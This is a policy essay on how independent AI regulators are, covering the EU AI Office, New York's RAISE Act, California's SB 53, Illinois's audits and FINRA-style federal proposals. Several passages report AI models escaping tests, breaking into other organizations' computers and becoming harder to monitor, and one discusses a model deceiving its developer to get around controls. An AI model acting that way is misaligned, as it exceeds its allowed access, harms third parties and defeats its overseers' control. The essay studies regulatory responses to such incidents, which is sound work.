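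In September 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney as the third data protection commissioner. She had been Facebook's head of public policy in Ireland and later a policy director at WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Privacy campaigners said that a former Meta lobbyist could not credibly regulate Meta. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about how Ireland had chosen her, and critics objected that the selection panel included a lawyer whose firm had worked for large technology companies.

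The Irish government defended the open competition that led to her selection, and the other two commissioners welcomed her. The European Commission replied that member states choose these officials and that it had no power to intervene.

Sweeney left Meta in 2021, and someone who knows how the company works could be useful to its regulator. The study of US securities lawyers described earlier also found that the revolving door does not always make officials lenient. But the Court of Justice requires data protection authorities to remain "above all suspicion of partiality", and an appointment like this makes that standard hard to meet. The usual remedy would be to recuse her from Meta's cases, but Meta has received most of the commission's largest fines, so she would miss much of the commission's most important work. A rule against appointing people who had recently lobbied for a major regulated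 company would be simpler, but it would shrink the pool of experts.

### An AI regulator inside the European Commission

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024 and put it in its digital policy department. The Commission appoints the office's staff and pays them from the EU budget. The office's head has no fixed term or special protection from reassignment, although permanent EU officials generally have secure employment.

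The legal powers belong to the Commission, which acts through the AI Office. National governments nominate the 27 commissioners, the European Parliament approves them as a group, and they serve for five years. EU treaties forbid them from taking instructions from any government. But the Commission's president can require any of them to resign, including Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

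This arrangement would probably fail the test the Court applied to Austria, because the AI Office's staff answer to the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. No court is likely to object, since the Court based its rulings on a right to independent supervision that the EU's treaties and charter of rights grant specifically for personal data.

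Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, set out three designs: oversight inside the Commission, an agency at arm's length from it, or a combination of the two. They preferred the combination because they thought it balanced the strengths and weaknesses of the other two. The EU chose oversight inside the Commission for general-purpose models.

That choice has one clear advantage over the GDPR. A single office covers the whole EU, so a developer cannot choose its supervisor by putting its headquarters in Dublin, and no member state can slow down a case to protect its own tax revenue. The Commission also has far more lawyers and political influence than a small agency would. The disadvantage is that the people deciding a case work close to every political interest in the Commission.

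### Powers, fines and changed dates

The obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then it relied on companies' goodwill. In the spring of 2026, for example, it was negotiating with OpenAI over an offer of access to a new cybersecurity model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

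The EU later amended the AI Act in a package known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

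The Commission's main powers are to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101) (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with €800 million under the GDPR.

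The power to keep a model off the European market may matter more than the fines. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Companies have procedural rights too. Rules that took effect on August 10 let them see the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The same rules cover how the Commission chooses independent experts to help evaluate models. Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

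The European Commission page *AI Scientific Panel* describes another source of outside advice, a panel of 60 experts, mostly academics, that can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. The Commission can renew the members' 24-month terms, so the panel is less independent of the Commission than their other jobs might suggest.

The AI Office is small for the work it has to do. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more staff, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget, which the Parliament and member states must approve. National governments therefore have some influence over the Office's size, even though they cannot dismiss its officials.

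### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations during tests. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. Either way, the Commission learned of both incidents from the companies rather than through its own monitoring.

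Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of the most capable models. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen explained that the office did not ask every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

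OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was pressing them on how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected the EU and what they had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

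By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not fined anyone or restricted a model.

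Moving from disclosure to a possible investigation in five or six months is quick for an office with new powers and about 35 enforcement staff. But the Irish commission also opened many inquiries in its first year under the GDPR, and its delays came later.

The first big legal dispute will probably be about whether the AI Act covers the hacks. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers quoted by Constantin think it does not cover them. Stanciuc reports a different argument, that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. The companies' duty to assess and reduce the risks of the models they sell would be much weaker if it did not cover what those models did in the laboratory. If the companies won, the AI Office could not act on some of the most dangerous models until they went on sale.

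Some campaigners fear that the office will only ask questions. An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to develop its own ability to check what companies report, because the strictest obligations depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

### Acting against governments

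The AI Act is much weaker against governments than against firms. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company operates the system. A police force that uses the same software to investigate ordinary crime is covered. Governments therefore have a reason to describe a borderline use as national security.

For other public uses, each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. The GDPR offers the same choice, and national rules vary widely. Germany generally does not allow such fines, while Ireland caps them at €1 million. In June 2025 the Irish commission fined the country's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over its collection of facial data for a public services card. It also ordered the department to stop within nine months unless it could find a valid legal basis. The order was the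 more serious penalty, because a fine on a ministry mostly moves money within the government.

The AI Act gives independent authorities an important role where governments use AI on people with little power to refuse. Member states must assign oversight of high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts to their data protection authorities, or to bodies whose independence is equally protected. The EU therefore requires the bodies that check a police force's AI to be more independent than those that check OpenAI's. That makes sense if the main danger is a government protecting itself, but governments may also want to protect a company. The Omnibus has delayed most of these high-risk rules until December 2027, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their main contact point.

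The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the AI Act against the EU's own institutions. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and €750,000 for most other violations. The Parliament and the member states jointly appoint the supervisor to a five-year term, renewable once, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss him or her. This shared power can cause a deadlock. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's term ended in December 2024, but he stayed in office because member states backed him while the Parliament preferred a Commission official.

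The European Data Protection Supervisor has been willing to confront the Commission. In March 2024 he found that its use of Microsoft's office software broke data protection law, and ordered it to suspend some data flows. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its arrangements, and he closed the case in July 2025. He had less success with Europol, the EU's police agency. In January 2022 he ordered it to delete data on people with no established link to crime. Later that year EU legislators left him in his post but removed the legal basis for his order, changing the law so that Europol could go on using much of the data. The General Court declined to hear his challenge to the change.

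### Pressure from the United States

The AI Office also has to consider the US government, which has no formal role in appointing or funding it. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European technology rules. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral.

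The same month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions they opposed. Four worked for campaign groups. The fifth, Thierry Breton, had been the commissioner responsible for the platform law until he left the Commission in 2024, so EU rules on tenure could not have protected him. Like the sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, the ban shows officials that a foreign government can penalize them personally.

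The Commission has still imposed large fines, including an €890 million fine on Google, announced in July 2026, for breaking competition rules for digital markets. According to Soares, Trump complained that Europe was "robbing" US firms and threatened to make it pay heavily.

Some evidence suggests that trade concerns can affect a case from inside the Commission. At the start of September 2025, the Commission was reportedly about to fine Google over its advertising business when Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected because of talks with Washington. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. The delay was short, but a trade commissioner would have had no say in a decision by a fully independent agency.

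An independent AI agency would not necessarily withstand US pressure better. It could ignore the trade commissioner, but it would still depend on the Commission to defend it by retaliating against tariffs or offering concessions on other issues. The AI Office's first cases may provoke less anger than a fine on Google did, because US regulators are investigating OpenAI and Anthropic too. An order to withdraw a leading American model from Europe would be a much harder test of whether the Office can withstand that pressure.

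## State AI laws in New York, California and Illinois

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier AI, and several states have started to regulate it themselves. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because they are similar and developers will offer the same models across the country.

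The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers. In New York, these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company therefore writes most of the standard that the state will hold it to, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. New York tries to limit this discretion by listing ten topics that a framework must describe "in detail", including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the risks of using its models internally.

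### New York's office inside a bank regulator

The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, puts an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, in charge. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), reports to the department's superintendent. The governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 202. Superintendent* (2014), the superintendent serves "at the pleasure of the governor", so the governor can remove the superintendent at will. Governor Kathy Hochul made Kaitlin Asrow acting superintendent in October 2025, and Hill (2026), in *NY Regulator's Fintech Unit Chief Is Ex-BigLaw, CFPB Analyst*, still described her as acting superintendent five months later.

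Large developers fund the office through a levy. The department divides the cost among them, and a developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share. Because so few companies share the cost, each will probably cover a noticeable part of the budget, as Washington Mutual did at the Office of Thrift Supervision. But an AI developer can't switch to a more lenient regulator, and would have to keep its models out of New York to avoid the office.

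The penalty for ignoring this duty is small. According to the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office can hold a hearing and then charge $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share. A company that refused to register for a whole year would owe $365,000 on top of its share.

DIGIT can write regulations and add reporting requirements, but the act does not let it halt a model or fine a company for hiding an incident. The attorney general has to sue, and a court can then impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act does not let the public sue over violations.

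The Department of Financial Services has confronted powerful firms before. In August 2012, less than a year after it opened, it accused the British bank Standard Chartered of hiding transactions with Iran and threatened to revoke its New York licence. The bank agreed to pay $340 million about a week later. The superintendent could have lost his job at any time, but he had the power to shut the bank out of New York. DIGIT has no comparable power over AI companies.

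### The 72-hour rule

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The act defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of, tampering with, or loss of control of a model if it leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

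Suppose a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is modest, the deception clause is probably the only one that would require the developer to report it, and the developer's lawyers could argue that the model exploited a weakness without deceiving anyone. DIGIT has the power to add reporting requirements and might be able to use it to cover such incidents.

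Most of what DIGIT learns will stay out of public view. New York's public records law does not apply to incident reports or to the quarterly summaries that developers must send on the risks of internal use. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report, but its information about incidents will be anonymized and aggregated. Secrecy may encourage developers to report more fully, and it keeps some useful details from attackers. But it also removes much of the embarrassment that makes an inspector general's findings hard to ignore.

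The act is not much of a check on Washington. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government".

### California's SB 53

In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The governor can dismiss its director at will. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law*. As in New York, these reports are exempt from public records requests.

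California's *SB 53* leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, but the law doesn't let other people sue a developer for ignoring its own framework.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply with the law. It predicts that the attorney general will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. It also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it does "a little, not enough".

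An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a framework that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the relevant wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months.

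*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November assessment from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favorable to SB 53, which it treats mainly as a way to collect evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, so that public bodies can check the companies' claims.

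The Carnegie assessment calls the law a "critical first step", but says California should strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. This concedes much of the objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation, because if outsiders cannot yet check companies' claims properly, California is relying more on trust than on verification. The assessment also says the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much too fast for annual reviews of safety frameworks to keep up.

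California and the AI companies it regulates recruit from the same small group of experts. Since working on the assessment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the assessment, has joined OpenAI. The state's law covers both companies. Michael Chen, who like the other two knows the law closely, has gone to California's Office of Emergency Services.

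### Voluntary verification in California and Connecticut

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law lets California's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues report that these organizations must show the agency they have "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Developers do not have to use them.

A company might still want an assessment because it could matter in court. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that if someone sues over harm from the system, the assessment will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This gives careful companies a reason to pay for an assessment and careless ones a reason to look for a lenient assessor. The rigor of these assessments will depend largely on the designation criteria, which the agency must produce by May 2027, and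 on whether the agency will withdraw a designation from an organization that approves everything.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a specialist body, the AI Standards and Safety Commission, to write standards for auditors and set procedures for suspending them. The final law gives this work to an existing agency. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and meet independence standards.

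Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend whether verification should become mandatory. He also asked for advice on embedded auditors, wider incident reporting and "kill switches" for shutting models down, with recommendations due on November 16.

In May 2026, Connecticut passed HB 5222, which allows a smaller experiment. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law lets the state select up to five verification organizations for a pilot. They will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, so neither the companies nor the evaluators decide what counts as good enough. The limit of five makes the evaluators easier to supervise, but it leaves less choice if some turn out to have ties to the industry.

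### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring audits. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The Illinois law calls for qualified professionals from outside the company, but these auditors can still depend on the developer for their income. The same arrangement produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat. Without rewriting the whole law, Illinois could reduce the pressure on auditors to please developers by assigning auditors itself or repeating a sample of their tests.

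California's registry may help a little, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters there and may hire auditors who have to register. But the registry opens a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

A compliance audit also has limited scope. If a developer's framework promises two weeks of testing for cyberattack skills, the auditor can establish whether the developer did it. The developer could pass even if two months of testing would have been more sensible.

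The full report stays with the developer, which must keep it for as long as the model is in use and five years after that. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), the developer must publish a redacted version and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that the same two offices receive incident reports within 72 hours. Sending these documents to both offices is a useful precaution, because an agency head who answers to the governor can't hide a bad audit that the attorney general also has.

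### What a violation could cost

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation would be at most this share of its revenue:

$1 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.00025%

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation. Alphabet takes in $1 million in about 80 seconds and $3 million in about four minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be $12 billion, or 12,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation. Even for a company that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, New York's first penalty could not exceed 0.2% of annual revenue.

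The RAISE Act was originally tougher. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026) reproduces a version with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. The legislature replaced that version before the law took effect. Even those penalties would have been trivial for Alphabet. The total could rise if courts treated every missing report or broken promise as a separate violation, but the fine alone would do little to deter a company that expects to gain tens of millions of dollars by releasing a model early.

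Other consequences could cost a company more. The RAISE Act does not affect rights and remedies under other laws, so proof that a company had misled the public about its safety practices could help customers or shareholders who sue for fraud. Insurers might raise their prices, and cautious customers such as banks might choose another supplier. State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection law, as a group of them did against OpenAI in October 2026. Most of these costs arise only once a violation becomes public, and the confidentiality rules make that less likely until the attorney general goes to court.

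### A freedom the states have not used

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns only the federal presidency, so states can still protect their own regulators from dismissal, within the limits of their constitutions. New York's constitution lets the governor remove department heads "in a manner to be prescribed by law", as Liebman quotes it in the *Albany Law Review*. The legislature could therefore probably require a good reason for dismissing the superintendent, or at least the head of DIGIT.

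States already protect some other regulators from dismissal. Members of California's Public Utilities Commission serve six-year terms, and only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house. The Illinois constitution lets the governor dismiss appointees for incompetence, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the state's supreme court held in *Lunding v. Walker* (1976) that judges could review the governor's reasons for dismissing a member of the elections board.

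California's utilities commission also shows the limits of such protection. In emails that became public in 2014, commission officials discussed with Pacific Gas and Electric, a company they regulated, which judge should hear one of the company's cases.

None of the new AI laws gives the official in charge a fixed term and protection from dismissal. In New York, the superintendent can remove deputies at will unless civil service law provides otherwise, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 203*. Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on AI incidents. A new governor will take office that month and can replace the agency's director immediately.

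The attorneys general are much better protected. Voters elect them in all three states, so neither the governor nor the president can fire them for suing a favored company. They already have lawyers, investigators and experience with large corporations. But they have many other cases to pursue, and nobody can make them bring one against an AI developer.

Elected prosecutors can also become targets. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, won a civil fraud case against Donald Trump in 2024. Federal prosecutors charged her with mortgage fraud in October 2025, after a referral from William Pulte, the housing official who also accused Lisa Cook. James denied the charges, and a judge dismissed them the next month because the government had unlawfully appointed the prosecutor. She kept her office throughout, and in November 2026 she set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New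 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to block most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Government Technology reported that states could also lose federal broadband money if they did not comply.

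An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides the state law, or the federal government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. DIGIT's levy protects its own budget from the broadband threat, but a governor who could lose money for rural internet connections has a reason to ask the office to be less strict.

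A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. The complaint has some merit where states make incompatible demands, but it is less convincing for these three laws, whose definitions and duties are similar. New York also allows DIGIT to accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least equivalent. Developers would then report once and send New York a copy.

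Companies could bring their own constitutional challenges. They might argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that applied to pork from other states. The RAISE Act also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

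A free-speech challenge may be a greater threat to these laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. AI developers could make the same objection to publishing their views on catastrophic risk. The states can reply that a safety report describes a product's hazards, which companies in many industries have to disclose.

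### Small staffs and campaign money

DIGIT announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect. Marc Gilman, its deputy director, led compliance at an AI security company, so he knows the industry without coming from one of the developers he will oversee. But an office with only a few officials will struggle to judge technical reports from companies that employ thousands of engineers.

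The states could share some of the work. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies and keeps the copies exempt from the state's public records law. If California received a report about the same model, officials could compare the two and notice if the company had left something out.

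California legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

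Companies can also direct spending like this at the attorneys general who enforce these laws. Attorneys general have to run for office, so a company that can't get one fired can pay for an opponent's advertisements.

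## Proposals for a US federal AI regulator

The US had no federal AI regulator in 2026, so the government relied on a small testing center, a voluntary scheme and export controls that Congress had written for other technologies. AI companies disliked this arrangement, so several of them proposed a regulator for their industry.

### What exists now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Fortune (2026) traces it to Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which led to the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. CAISI evaluates models that companies choose to share, and it cannot order a company to do anything. Its head answers to the commerce secretary and has no legal protection from dismissal.

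The Trump administration had mostly opposed AI regulation until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* describes how Mythos and its successor Fable made the White House reconsider. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared checks on new models to drug approval.

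On June 2 President Trump asked agencies in an executive order to set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that the government could get access to a model for up to 30 days and run classified tests on it. The National Security Agency leads the program. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check its terms.

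### The June export-control order

The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, when it used export-control law to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two strongest models. Both were unavailable to everyone until July 1. OpenAI also made significant changes to its next model, Sol, at the government's request.

Officials had good reason to worry that a model able to find unknown flaws in software could help attackers break into banks or power companies before anyone fixed the flaws. Two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models like Mythos posed very real risks to cybersecurity and that the government should be able to block dangerous ones. But he also asked for safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

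The June 12 order had no such safeguards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" that the government improvised from powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. Export-control law exempts such decisions from most rules on public notice and judicial review. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems it had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bullock does not say whether the order was justified, because that depends on how serious the flaw behind it was. He objects that officials were unprepared and had to act in a hurry.

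The government lifted the restrictions on both companies after informal negotiations. An administration could use the same discretion to spare a company it liked.

### How FINRA works

Many of the proposals start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine a firm, suspend a broker, or ban either from the business.

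*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, and the board fills the public seats itself. Neither the president nor the SEC chooses any of the governors, who can serve two consecutive three-year terms.

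FINRA gets most of its funding from compulsory fees on the firms and their trades. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can rewrite them. It also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can remove a governor who abuses the position or fails without good reason to enforce the rules. Governors are therefore better protected than members of the accounting oversight board, whom the SEC can dismiss at will.

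FINRA's enforcement record is mixed. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty ever, over outages and misleading information. But a committee of FINRA's own board found in 2009 that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud from several sources years before it collapsed.

FINRA also leaves many offenders in the industry. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who got complaints removed from their public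 records were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA has since tightened the rules on removing complaints.

These failures do not show that a government agency would have done better. The SEC also missed Stanford's fraud for years, despite warnings from its own examiners. Steele (2026) reasonably concludes in *Financial Crises Teach Us* that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in AI but cannot replace public oversight.

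FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually anger one of them without much harm to itself. An AI version might have six important members, each with a large share of the votes and the expertise.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that ordered a company to withdraw its main product would face the same objection, and might have to wait for a government agency to confirm the order.

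### From Google's plan to a stalled executive order

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. In June, Google adopted the structure in a policy paper and called the body a "FARO".

On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published a similar plan. A board of independent technical experts would oversee the testing of new models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would supervise. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the tests to release a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the idea.

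Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, which Claims Journal republished, said the plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the events of June. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not establish who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would use, or what powers the SEC would have over AI companies.

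The Trump administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but the effort had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

OpenAI proposed a weaker arrangement in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and that policymakers would still have to build most of what the plan needs to work.

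### Thomas's design

Thomas fills in many details that the companies left out. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of any federal agency that supervises AI. To protect oversight from that power, Thomas relies on a private nonprofit board, whose members the president could not remove.

Every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to follow the board's rules. US developers would elect the industry governors, and there would be two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so most would outlast the president who was in office when they joined. Only the board could remove a governor.

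New independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. Thomas hopes this will produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let developers reject anyone likely to be hard on them. Developers could also keep seats empty until the independent governors lost their majority. Letting independent governors stay until their successors take office would remove much of the incentive to do this.

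The removal rule has a similar weakness, because Thomas does not say what grounds or how many votes the board would need. Suppose there are seven independent governors and five from industry. If a simple majority can remove a governor, the five industry governors need only two independents to remove a third who has upset a large developer. Requiring a two-thirds vote and a stated cause would make this harder. If the board protected its own members, the supervising agency could use a narrow removal power like the one the SEC has over FINRA.

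The supervisor would be an expanded CAISI, separate from NIST but still in the Commerce Department. It would have to approve every rule the board wrote, because courts limit the power of private regulators. It could also ask the board for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks companies would then act quickly, because they would rather draft the rule themselves. To restrain a politically motivated supervisor, he would limit the subjects it could cover, require public comment and written reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

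A model would have to pass the organization's safety tests before a company could use it, even internally. Staff separate from the test designers would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The organization would impose lighter penalties such as extra testing, while the supervisor would normally impose large fines and suspend models already on the market.

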